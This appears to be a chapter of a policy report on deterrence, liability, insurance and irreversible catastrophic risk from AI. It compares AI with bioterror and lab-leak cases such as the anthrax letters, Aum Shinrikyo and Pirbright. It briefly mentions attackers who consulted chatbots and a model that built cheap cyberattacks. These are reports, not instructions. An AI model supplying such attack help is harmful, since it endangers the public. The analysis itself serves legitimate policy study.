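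Until 1846, English courts gave a dead person's family no civil claim for the death, so a railway company could owe damages to a passenger it had maimed but nothing to the family of one it had killed.

### Why punishment still works against murder

Punishment can be useful even when the harm is irreversible, as with murder. A court cannot help the person who died, and few murderers could pay the family much, so the law relies on the threat of prison.

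The threat of punishment probably prevents many murders. Police solve homicides far more often than property crimes, and cities that hire more police tend to have fewer killings. This isn't clear evidence that people fear a trial, since the presence of officers also prevents violence, as Nagin found for other crimes. Researchers have debated for decades whether the death penalty prevents more murders than long imprisonment does, without settling the question. Some killers act in a rage without weighing the consequences, and most people would not kill even if it were legal. Still, murder is the clearest case of a harm that no one can compensate and that the threat of punishment reduces.

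The threat of prison only has to reduce murder, though, because a country can survive the murders that remain. Suppose 1,000 people think seriously about killing someone this year, and fear of prison stops 900 of them, so 100 people die. If each of the 1,000 could kill a million people and the threat still stopped 900, 100 million would die. Becker's calculation, which tolerates some ordinary offences, would then favour spending enormous sums to prevent every attack.

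Because murder is common, a state can also correct its mistakes. It can count killings each year, see whether a new policy worked, and lock up a murderer before he kills again. With a catastrophe that happens only once, a state has no earlier cases from which to estimate its chance of catching those responsible or to learn that the penalty is too weak.

### No claimant and no court

The police and courts can punish a murder because they still function afterward. Weil pointed out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that courts might stop functioning after a lesser catastrophe. Weil was responding to Anthropic, which had urged California legislators in 2024 to focus "on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" by holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier signed a statement that called reducing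 the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Weil's objection is decisive for extinction, since a penalty that no one will be alive to impose can't deter anyone. Anthropic's position is easier to defend for disasters that leave the courts working and the company able to pay.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large to compensate, so he proposes punitive damages after near misses. His claim about expected harm depends on probabilities that nobody can measure, but even small ones could make it true. A 0.1% chance of a $100 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $100 billion, about five times the total losses that Americans reported to the FBI from online crime in 2025.

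The American judge Richard Posner took a similar view of the law in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), the Center for Effective Government's comment on the book, Posner was concerned with events that carry a small but plausible risk of human extinction, such as asteroids, bioterrorism and accidents with particle accelerators. The chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks* argues that the law does little to control such events, and that lawyers may be raising the danger by exaggerating how much vigorous measures against terrorism would harm civil liberties.

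Posner wanted governments to weigh such risks in money before anyone took them. A hostile review in Mises Daily, published by a libertarian American institute, reports that he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, and treats the figure as proof that the whole method is absurd. If anything, the estimate was low, since it comes to about $94,000 for each person then alive, when American regulators were valuing the prevention of one death at several million dollars. But even a rough price is useful to an agency that acts beforehand, though not to a court that can act only afterwards. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would cost $600 million on average, which the agency can compare with what an experiment is worth.

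More liability may also be the wrong response. *Litigating Catastrophe*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that lawsuits make catastrophes more likely under some conditions, and that the tort system should sometimes remove liabilities as well as add them. Lawsuits could have this effect by driving out companies that make protective products. By the mid-1980s, they had driven most American makers of whooping-cough vaccine out of the market, and in 1986 Congress passed a law to send most claims to a compensation fund instead. Lawsuits could also drive out developers of defensive tools.

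### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if technology gave many people the power to cause a catastrophe. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Balls cannot be put back, meaning that a technology cannot be un-invented.

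Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined history, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not keep the secret for long, and governments could hardly confiscate all the glass. Sooner or later, extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy cities.

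Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world is governed very differently. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. In his account, the world today has limited means of preventing crimes and of making states cooperate, and its people have a wide range of motives. They include an "apocalyptic residual" who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

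Punishment cannot deter that last group. Bostrom thinks they plausibly make up more than one in a million people, which would be over 8,000 today, and writes that deterrence would be inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught (a q of 100% in Becker's formula). He guesses that halving their number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because with some technologies, one such person would be enough to cause the harm.

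Bostrom concludes that general protection would require states to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. To show what this might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that software monitors in real time. At about $140 a person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. He regards the objections to it as serious but sets most of them aside. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

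The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson had seen no data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage through guns, germs, hacking or anything else, and feared that policy built on extreme cases would be bad policy, just as hard cases make bad law. It is fair to ask for data from anyone who says the danger is already growing. The cheap attacks that GLM-5.3 built from Firefox fixes are some evidence of growing danger from hacking, though they show what an attack costs and not how much damage it does. The demand for data is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who argues that the dangerous invention could come suddenly, because a record of past attacks would not reveal such an invention.

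A harder objection is that universal surveillance could produce a permanent tyranny, itself an irreversible harm, and could turn some of the people it watches into enemies of the state. If the chance of a black ball is small, surveillance might well be the larger risk. Bostrom's narrower suggestions avoid much of this problem. One is to have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories do not need their own machines.

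### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists worked out in the 1970s how irreversibility should affect a decision made before the facts are known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners could put off building the road, but once they built it they couldn't restore the old forest. Henry proved that even a planner who doesn't mind risk will choose the irreversible option too often if they replace uncertain quantities with their averages.

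Suppose a developer could release a model that would bring $10 million of benefits in each of two years. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the second year brings a loss of $120 million instead. By the end of the first year, researchers will know whether it is dangerous.

| Choice ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 if safe (90%) | Year 2 if dangerous (10%) | Expected total |
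|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, for good | 10 | 10 | −120 | 10 + 9 − 12 = 7 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Release now, withdraw if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 + 9 = 19 |

The permanent release would pass a conventional cost-benefit test because its expected value, $7 million, is positive. Waiting is worth $2 million more, since it gives up $10 million in the first year but avoids an expected loss of $12 million. A release that the developer can take back is better than either, and a hosted model roughly offers this option while published weights do not.

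Quasi-option value is the advantage of waiting for information. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* defines it as the value of waiting minus the value of the best immediate commitment, which here is 9 − 7 = 2. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher instead compared waiting with the prospect of learning to waiting without it. If the developer would learn nothing, a release in the second year would have an expected value of 9 − 12 = −3, so it would never release and would get zero. By this definition, the quasi-option value is 9 − 0 = 9. It works like a tax on the permanent release, lowering the value of releasing now from 7 to −2, so the developer should wait under either definition.

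Irreversibility doesn't always justify delay. If the first year's benefits were $15 million, releasing at once would be worth $12 million and waiting would still be worth $9 million. Waiting also has no benefit if no new information will emerge. The OECD reports that one of the few attempts to measure quasi-option value, for forests in Costa Rica, found that it mattered much less than ordinary questions about the forest's value.

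Fisher and Hanemann discuss how sometimes only the irreversible act provides the information. Nobody knows whether a seabed holds oil until somebody drills. This gives a stronger reason to go ahead on some scale, and the question becomes how small a trial would be enough. Laboratory tests reveal some of an AI model's dangers, but others may appear only when the public starts using it. A hosted trial with a limited number of users can provide that information while the developer keeps the power to stop.

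Liability gives a developer a reason to wait only if it will have to pay. The figures in the table assume that the developer would bear the whole $120 million, and in that case it does better to wait. A developer with only $30 million to lose would pay $3 million on average, so a permanent release is worth 10 + 9 − 3 = $16 million to it, compared with $9 million for waiting. If no court would ever hold the developer liable, a permanent release is worth $19 million, the same as a release it could take back, so it has no financial reason to keep the power to withdraw its model.

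Competition can remove the incentive to wait, even for a developer that would pay in full for any harm it caused. If a rival's release would cut the developer's second-year benefit from $10 million to $6 million, waiting is worth only $5.4 million, while releasing at once is worth $7 million.

### When precaution is irreversible too

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) turns this reasoning into a rule for governments. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later. In the example, the power to withdraw the model is worth up to $10 million, because a release with that power yields $19 million and waiting yields $9 million. For catastrophes, Sunstein added a separate principle that calls for special precautions against the worst case.

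He also warned that precautions can cause irreversible losses. The OECD makes the same point about climate change, where a government may spend money it can never recover if it acts, or allow warming it can never reverse if it waits. A regulator who treats delaying a medical technology as the safe choice overlooks the people who die before it arrives.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) took this argument much further than Sunstein. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if everyone's risk of death fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Under these assumptions, launching an AI that has a probability x of killing everyone at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for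 any x below about 97%.

The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If the technology added only 20 years, the same formula would allow a risk of no more than 33%. The formula also compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, the best choice is often to wait, usually for less than ten years, and he favours reaching the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This analysis counts only people alive today, and Bostrom notes that if future generations count as well, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

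Before Bostrom's paper appeared, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compared gambling on advanced AI to a taxi driver's proposal to jump an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% chance of killing you and your family, and any sane passenger would refuse. After Bostrom's paper, Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, called the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a heart patient considering risky surgery, who has far more to gain than five minutes. But the patient chooses for himself, while a developer who launches an AI system with such risks would be choosing for everyone, including people who would refuse the odds.

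Withholding a powerful model can also delay defenders more than attackers. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a developer that keeps such a model to itself while others look for substitutes. Well-funded attackers may steal the weights, copy the model's abilities through its public service or use a foreign rival. Small organisations trying to defend themselves often can't. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative rather than measured values, attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43.

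After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute. Immediate release would give the model to the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders, but also to nearly all the opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and nobody could recall the copies. Commey counts that irreversibility as a further disadvantage of publishing weights and compares four policies, from controlled access to release with few restrictions. Each is best under some assumptions about how fast the attackers move, how much the defenders gain and how severe the irreversible losses are.

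## Biological attacks and laboratory accidents

Governments have worried about irreversible harm from living organisms for much longer than about AI. Nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. Only a few attacks and laboratory accidents are well documented, but some of those records cover the period from the first warning to the last payment to victims.

### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to two American senators and several news organisations. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, according to the US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). Another 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution. A contaminated postal centre in Washington stayed closed for two years, and one in New Jersey for more than three.

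Investigators spent over 600,000 hours on the case and considered more than 1,000 suspects. At first they could not trace the spores to a particular laboratory's stock because the necessary genetic tests did not yet exist. In 2007 the new tests led them to a single flask at an army laboratory in Maryland, kept by a researcher named Bruce Ivins. Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins killed himself in July 2008, so the case against him never went to trial.

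The department concluded that Ivins had acted alone. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports a scientific committee's finding that the laboratory evidence was consistent with the flask being the source but did not rule out others. The committee took no view on anyone's guilt. According to *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 million* (Wiser, Gordon and Engelberg, 2011), up to 219 people had access to the flask's spores. The rest of the evidence was circumstantial, such as the late hours Ivins had worked just before each mailing. A jury might well have convicted him, but we can't know.

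Before 2007, suspicion had fallen on the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same laboratory. The FBI's interest in him was public from August 2002. The genetic evidence cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask. The government agreed to pay him $5.8 million, according to ABA Journal's *Scientist to Get $5.8M Settlement from DOJ in Anthrax Case*. Mistakes like this also weaken deterrence, which depends on the guilty faring worse than the innocent.

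The family of Robert Stevens, the first person to die, sued the government for failing to secure its anthrax. Their case led to the 2008 ruling by Florida's Supreme Court on the duty to guard against theft. The family settled in 2011, after eight years, for $2.5 million, less than half of what Hatfill received. The government admitted no fault and argued that taxpayers aren't liable for an employee's unpredictable violence. No other suit over the 22 infections had got so far. The settlement also kept many documents about the laboratory from the public, so other laboratories could learn less from the case than they could have from a trial.

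### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese police had far more warning. Aum Shinrikyo was a religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an imminent apocalypse. In 1989 its members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who opposed the sect, along with his wife and baby son. A follower tipped off the police, but they did not solve the case. *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of a former police chief's memoir, suggests that a determined investigation might have stopped the later killings.

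In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three leaders of Aum Shinrikyo for buying land fraudulently, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on it. Drawing on interviews with former members, Bleek recounts in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the sect took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. No raid came, and the sect resumed work in 1992, more than a year after a minor fraud case had unintentionally stopped the programme. Bleek concludes that the lack of consequences for its early crimes emboldened the sect.

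The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025) gives the dates of what followed, based on interviews with Takashi Kakimi, who was in charge of criminal investigations at the National Police Agency.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June 1994 | A nerve gas attack in the city of Matsumoto kills eight people |
| 16 November 1994 | A police laboratory reports traces of the gas, sarin, in soil near a sect building |
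| 25 November 1994 | Kakimi's bureau draws up a plan to search the sect's premises within two to three months |
| 15 December 1994 | Police chiefs meet for an hour and decide that a search is premature |
| 24 February 1995 | The bureau decides to search in early March with about 3,000 investigators |
| 17 March 1995 | The police effectively settle on 22 March |
| 20 March 1995 | Sect members release sarin on five Tokyo subway trains |
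| 22 March 1995 | The police search the premises |

The attack killed 13 people, and a fourteenth died of its effects in 2020. Kakimi told The Japan Times (2025) that the police had been "completely behind". He explained that they lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the two kidnapping cases on which they had based their plan. They had to rely on such cases partly because of a gap in the law. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* notes that Japan banned the production and possession of sarin only after the attack. If possession had been a crime in November 1994, the soil samples would have given the police a more direct reason to search.

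Once Japanese authorities acted, they punished the crimes of the Aum Shinrikyo sect thoroughly. According to The Japan Times (2019), prosecutors indicted 192 people, and Japan executed 13 of them in July 2018, 23 years after the Tokyo subway attack.

Victims received much less from the sect than the courts awarded. The sect went bankrupt in 1996 and paid out ¥1.54 billion, about 40% of what it owed, before the proceedings ended in 2008. Kyodo News' *Bankruptcy process at Aum ends; taxpayers to foot rest of redress* (2008) reports that the state then offered each victim up to ¥30 million (roughly $300,000). A US embassy cable, published as Scoop's *Diet Passes Law to Aid Victims of Aum Shinrikyo Attacks*, explains that the law let the government recover this money from Aleph, the sect's main successor. The state has paid about ¥3 billion, about twice what the sect paid. Aleph has ignored a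 court order to pay survivors and families another ¥1 billion.

Japan has also watched the successor groups since 2000, under a law that applies only to organisations that have already committed mass murder. *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026), a news report by 日本時事新聞, describes the authorities' ninth request to extend the surveillance, made on 2 November 2026. Officials had inspected the groups' premises 106 times since January 2024. In September a government commission barred Aleph for six months from accepting gifts and using certain buildings because it had again left required information out of its reports, according to 公安審査委員会's *談話* (2026). In 1994 the police could not enter a sect building without first proving a kidnapping, but inspectors now can.

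### Attackers who do not fear punishment

A harsher penalty would hardly have stopped Asahara. Japan already had the death penalty, and its police arrested him within two months of the subway attack. But he had gone unpunished for murder for more than five years, and he expected the existing order to collapse. In Becker's formula, a person who thinks the state will soon fall sets q, the chance of punishment, near zero, however competent the police are. Japanese courts later found that he had ordered the subway attack to head off the coming raid, although fear of a raid in 1990 had led the sect to dismantle its weapons. By 1995 Asahara was already responsible for many deaths, so another attack could add little to his punishment.

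Ivins, if he was guilty, was quite different. According to the Justice Department, his life's work on anthrax was close to failure and an attack promised to revive it. The department also says he took steps to mislead investigators, which a man indifferent to punishment would not have bothered to do. He probably expected to avoid being caught, and he did for nearly seven years. Better forensic science may deter someone in his position, because researchers with access to dangerous stocks now know that investigators can trace spores back to a flask.

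Some attackers intend to die. On 1 January 2025, a serving American soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla truck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before it exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT while planning the explosion. OpenAI said the chatbot gave him publicly available information and warned him against illegal acts. In his notes, he called the explosion a wake-up call for the country and wrote that he wanted relief from the deaths he had seen and caused in war. That May, a man died bombing a fertility clinic in California, and federal prosecutors said he had also consulted an AI chat program. The only person left to charge was his alleged supplier, who died in custody the next month.

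No court could punish these men, and nothing suggests they would have considered a longer sentence for misusing a chatbot. Their cases are weak evidence about what AI contributes, since people bombed buildings long before chatbots existed, but they are better evidence about motive. They show that people willing to die to make a point already use these tools, which makes Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" more plausible than it may sound.

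The law may still deter the people such an attacker needs. Aum's attacks depended on scientists, drivers and guards, and on many ordinary followers who, Bleek notes, probably did not know what they were helping to make. Suppose a plot needs 20 people and each has a 5% chance of losing their nerve and telling the police. The chance that at least one does so is about 64%, compared with about 10% for a plot of two. An attacker who can ask an AI model instead of a colleague needs fewer people who fear prison or might tell the police.

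### The escape at Pirbright

Liability ought to work better for accidents than for attacks, because laboratories can be found and have budgets and insurers. In August 2007, cattle three miles from a research site at Pirbright, in southern England, fell ill with foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of livestock. The virus had come from the site, which housed the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and a commercial vaccine maker, Merial. Official inquiries concluded that it had probably escaped through old, leaking drains. The institute, the company and the farming ministry had discussed repairing them for years without agreeing who would pay.

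Mondaq's *Environmental torts and pure economic loss* reports that the authorities culled animals and restricted livestock movements throughout England, and that a ban stopped exports to the rest of the European Union. Fourteen farmers sued the institute, Merial and the ministry. Seven had infected animals and settled. The other seven had healthy animals that they could not move or sell at the usual price, as FarmingUK explains. The judge dismissed their claims in March 2009, and Tugendhat (2009) confirmed that decision when he dealt with the costs in *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health*.

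The farmers lost even though nobody seriously disputed where the virus had come from. English law does not usually compensate purely financial losses, and the judge found that the defendants owed the farmers no duty to prevent them. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners v. Institute for Animal Health* (2009) notes that the claims failed in nuisance and under *Rylands v Fletcher* as well as in negligence. *Rylands* imposes strict liability for dangerous things that escape from someone's land, so it seems to fit an escaped virus. Courts fear that allowing such claims would create unlimited liability for a single mistake. That fear is reasonable when one outbreak affects every livestock farmer in the country, but accidents on that scale are also the ones most worth preventing.

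The outbreak cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry more than £100 million. Suppose the site expected to pay £5 million of that to farmers with sick animals. Spending £1 million on new drains to remove a 5% chance of such an outbreak would save the country about £7 million on average, but would save the site only £250,000 in damages. Mondaq (2009) described the judgment as reassuring for liability insurers.

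### The influenza of 1977

In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished twenty years earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to it before, and a common estimate is that it killed about 700,000. Influenza normally mutates constantly, but this strain had barely changed in two decades, so scientists soon suspected that it had been stored in a freezer.

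According to Pielke's *The Original Pandemic Lab Leak Debate*, the World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory leak in January 1978. Pielke points out that the escape of a virus from a vaccine trial would have implicated China or the Soviet Union, and that laboratory escapes reflect badly on researchers in general. The governments and scientists best placed to find evidence of a leak had reasons not to look for it, much like an AI developer that is better off without a test report.

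Forty-nine years later, a study led by Joel Wertheim found genetic changes in the 1977 virus typical of viruses grown in laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Recent pandemic viruses, including SAR-CoV-2, spread directly to people without adaptation*. Wertheim thinks the virus may have come from a failed vaccine trial. Outside experts whom Zimmer (2026) interviewed for the New York Times found the work persuasive, though nobody has found direct evidence of such a trial. Genetic evidence can suggest that a virus spent time in a laboratory, but it doesn't identify which one.

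Nobody has paid compensation for the 1977 flu outbreak or answered for it in court. Even a signed confession would now do little for the victims' families, who would have to sue a foreign government, which courts rarely allow, and show that a relative who died nearly half a century ago had this strain. If an institution considering such a vaccine trial in 1976 had thought only of liability, it would have put the expected cost at zero.

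### Why biosecurity came to rely on control before harm

American law on dangerous pathogens also used to apply only after misuse. In 1995 an Ohio man with links to extremist groups bought dangerous bacteria by mail. Having them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over false statements in his order, and he received probation. Congress responded in 1996 by requiring laboratories that shipped or received certain pathogens to register with the government. After the anthrax letters, it extended this requirement to everyone who held those pathogens and added FBI background checks. Anyone who holds them without registering can now go to prison for up to five years, even if nobody is hurt.

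These controls have failed too. Ivins was an authorised researcher, and Pirbright had a government licence. The ministry that licensed the site also paid for much of the research there, and Britain later moved the inspections to its independent workplace safety regulator. Licensing is only as reliable as the inspections behind it, and it gives little information about the intentions of people who already have access. Still, registration made the search for Ivins's flask more feasible, because only a limited number of laboratories held the strain and investigators could ask all of them for samples.

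Companies now make DNA to order, so governments also want to know who is buying it. Under voluntary rules that many of the largest companies follow, a supplier compares each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen orders. An executive order of May 2025 called for a revision of that rule within 90 days, but the deadline passed without one. The same order paused federal funding for some kinds of dangerous research and promised a new policy on it, which was also late.

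At the start of 2026, no American law required every supplier to screen its orders. Britain's screening guidance was voluntary. The European Commission had proposed a law in December 2025 requiring screening, but it still needed the approval of the European Parliament and member states. Voluntary screening depends on suppliers being willing to pay for checks and accept that they may lose customers to rivals that don't screen.

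### Putting a price on risky research

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then researchers at Oxford, suggested putting a price on risky research instead of using licences that simply allow or forbid it. They were concerned with experiments that make viruses more transmissible in order to study them. Supporters expect these experiments to help prevent pandemics, while critics fear they will cause one. The benefits and risks are hard to compare directly because nobody can put a figure on knowledge that does not exist yet.

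The proposal requires only an estimate of the risk. The government can either commission one or require the laboratory to buy liability insurance, which leaves the estimate to insurers. The funding body then adds the price of the risk to the project's budget and decides, as it does with any grant, whether the science is worth the money.

Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and carries a one-in-a-million chance of an epidemic that would cost $5 trillion. The expected harm is $5 million, so the full cost, including that harm, is $6 million. If the scientists can spend another $1 million to make an accident ten times less likely, the full cost falls to $2.5 million. They would have no financial reason to spend it unless they were charged for the expected harm.

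The risk is hard to estimate. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Thomas Inglesby calculated that a year of such work in one laboratory could be expected to cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done some of the best-known experiments, estimated that the work would start a pandemic less than once in billions of years. At a one-in-100,000 risk, the experiment in the example would cost $51 million, while at one in a billion the surcharge would be $5,000. An agency would have to choose between estimates that far apart, but it could do so publicly and before the experiment.

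Compulsory insurance has a further weakness. A liability insurer charges for what courts would make its customer pay, and an English court would have awarded nothing to the uninfected farms after the Pirbright leak. Had the 1977 virus come from an insured laboratory, the insurer would never have received a claim. For laboratories, a government charge based on expected harm looks better than compulsory insurance, unless the law on economic loss and proof also changes.

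### Why attacks are rare

Many of these measures guard against very rare events. Bleek counted the anthrax letters and Aum's programme as the only two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. Aum had about 10,000 members, millions of dollars and trained scientists, but its biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. Its leader, Asahara, came to believe that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

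Law and fear of detection may have helped prevent biological attacks. Aum chose not to order from legitimate suppliers because it feared that the police could trace the purchase, and it stopped work when it expected a raid. Most violent groups also want recruits and sympathisers, whom a plague would repel. A sceptic can fairly conclude that ordinary policing, revulsion and the difficulty of the work already keep the danger low, and that further controls would mostly burden honest vaccine researchers.

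The record is too short to show how low the yearly chance of a successful mass attack is. If it were 2%, there would still be a 55% chance of seeing no such attack in 30 years. At 0.1%, that chance would be 97%. A history with no such attack is consistent with both rates, but they imply very different spending on prevention. It also matters which of the sceptic's reasons best explains the absence of such attacks. Aum's members failed largely through incompetence, and Bleek warns that later groups may be less inept. If lack of skill has been the main barrier, AI models that supply skill would weaken it without changing the fear of getting caught.

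### How far the comparison with AI reaches

AI misuse most resembles these cases when a few people can harm a great many and the evidence arrives late. It could also cause financial losses much like those in the Pirbright case. If a hacked model shut down a payment network, most victims would be shops that lost a day's trade, and a court that followed the Pirbright judgment would dismiss their claims.

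Biosecurity officials have advantages that AI regulators lack. The list of dangerous pathogens is short, and a few hundred American laboratories hold them, so officials can inspect them all. More than a billion people use AI models, nearly all of them for harmless purposes, and the same request can come from a nurse or a poisoner. A government can also order a laboratory to destroy a flask and send someone to check, which it cannot do with published model weights. But the provider of a hosted model may notice misuse early, whereas the army learned that anthrax had left Ivins's flask only after people had died.

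Controls on materials keep some of their value against biological attacks whichever model the attacker consults. Even someone with an open-weight model still needs laboratory supplies, and a DNA synthesis company that screens its orders can turn them down. A cyberattacker needs a computer and a target, and if the model runs on that same computer, no supplier is in a position to refuse them.

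## Insurance, shared liability and punitive damages for near misses

If no supplier can turn an attacker away, the companies that build and host the models face more pressure to prevent the harm. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, and expects conflict over who pays. Several proposals would fix the weaknesses that make liability a poor deterrent to very large harms.

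| Proposal | Who pays | When | Failure it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums, and then its insurer | Premiums before any harm, compensation after it | Developers too poor to fear a large award |
| The nuclear model | The operator's insurer, then all operators | After an accident, up to a fixed sum | Small funds for victims and disputes over whom to sue |
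| Shared residual liability | Rival developers | Once the developer at fault runs out of money | Harm larger than any one company's assets |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer that caused a smaller harm | After the smaller harm and before a catastrophe | Harms after which nobody could sue |
| The state as insurer | Taxpayers | Once private cover runs out | Victims left without compensation |

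### Compulsory insurance

The legal-advice start-up with $3 million had no reason to spend $1 million on testing, although testing would halve a 20% chance of a $50 million harm. If the law required it to insure the full $50 million, a fair premium would be $10 million without the tests and $5 million with them, so spending $1 million on testing would save it $5 million. The start-up might be unable to afford either premium and would then close, as many small Texas drillers did when the state required them to hold bonds. Closing is the right result if its customers would not pay enough to cover the harm it does.

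The insurer has to be able to see whether the start-up ran the tests. If it can't, and charges every such company $7.5 million, the start-up saves nothing by testing. The start-up no longer risks its own $3 million either, because the insurer pays the claims. Economists call the resulting loss of care moral hazard. Insurers often limit it by making customers pay the first part of any claim, but here a $1 million share would make testing worth only $100,000 to the start-up.

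Cristian Trout, who works for the AI insurer AIUC, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can price each customer's risk separately, inspect the customer's work, make safety measures a condition of cover and refuse claims from customers who broke the terms. It can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules, since both reduce claims.

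Insurers have sometimes helped prevent harm. American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* cites the institute's ratings of how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Car buyers have little financial reason to care about pedestrians, but insurers have to pay injured pedestrians' claims.

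Insurance against cyberattacks is a less encouraging precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. An insurer that inspects strictly can lose customers to a less strict competitor. The insurers also arguably helped to finance the criminals by routinely reimbursing ransoms.

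For that reason, Trout favours a narrow legal requirement for a few leading developers to insure against only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover all of these developers. Trout expects insurance to help most with accidents that harm strangers, because companies already lose customers over faulty products, but optimistic founders can easily underestimate the risk of a rare disaster that affects other people.

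Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that a company owns and uses only for itself. A captive doesn't give any outsider a financial reason to inspect the developer. CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives.

### What insurers will cover now

Insurers are mostly moving away from covering AI. According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurers filed in 2026 to exclude AI from upcoming policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of these requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a claimant's allegation alone could end the cover. Insurers may not use the exclusions they file, though, and AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause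 "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

A small specialist market for AI insurance is also growing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers explicitly cover losses from models that become less accurate, false output or deepfake fraud. Older policies were written without AI in mind, so they leave it unclear whether many other losses are covered. The comparison relies on insurers' public descriptions, so it probably overstates how many claims they would pay.

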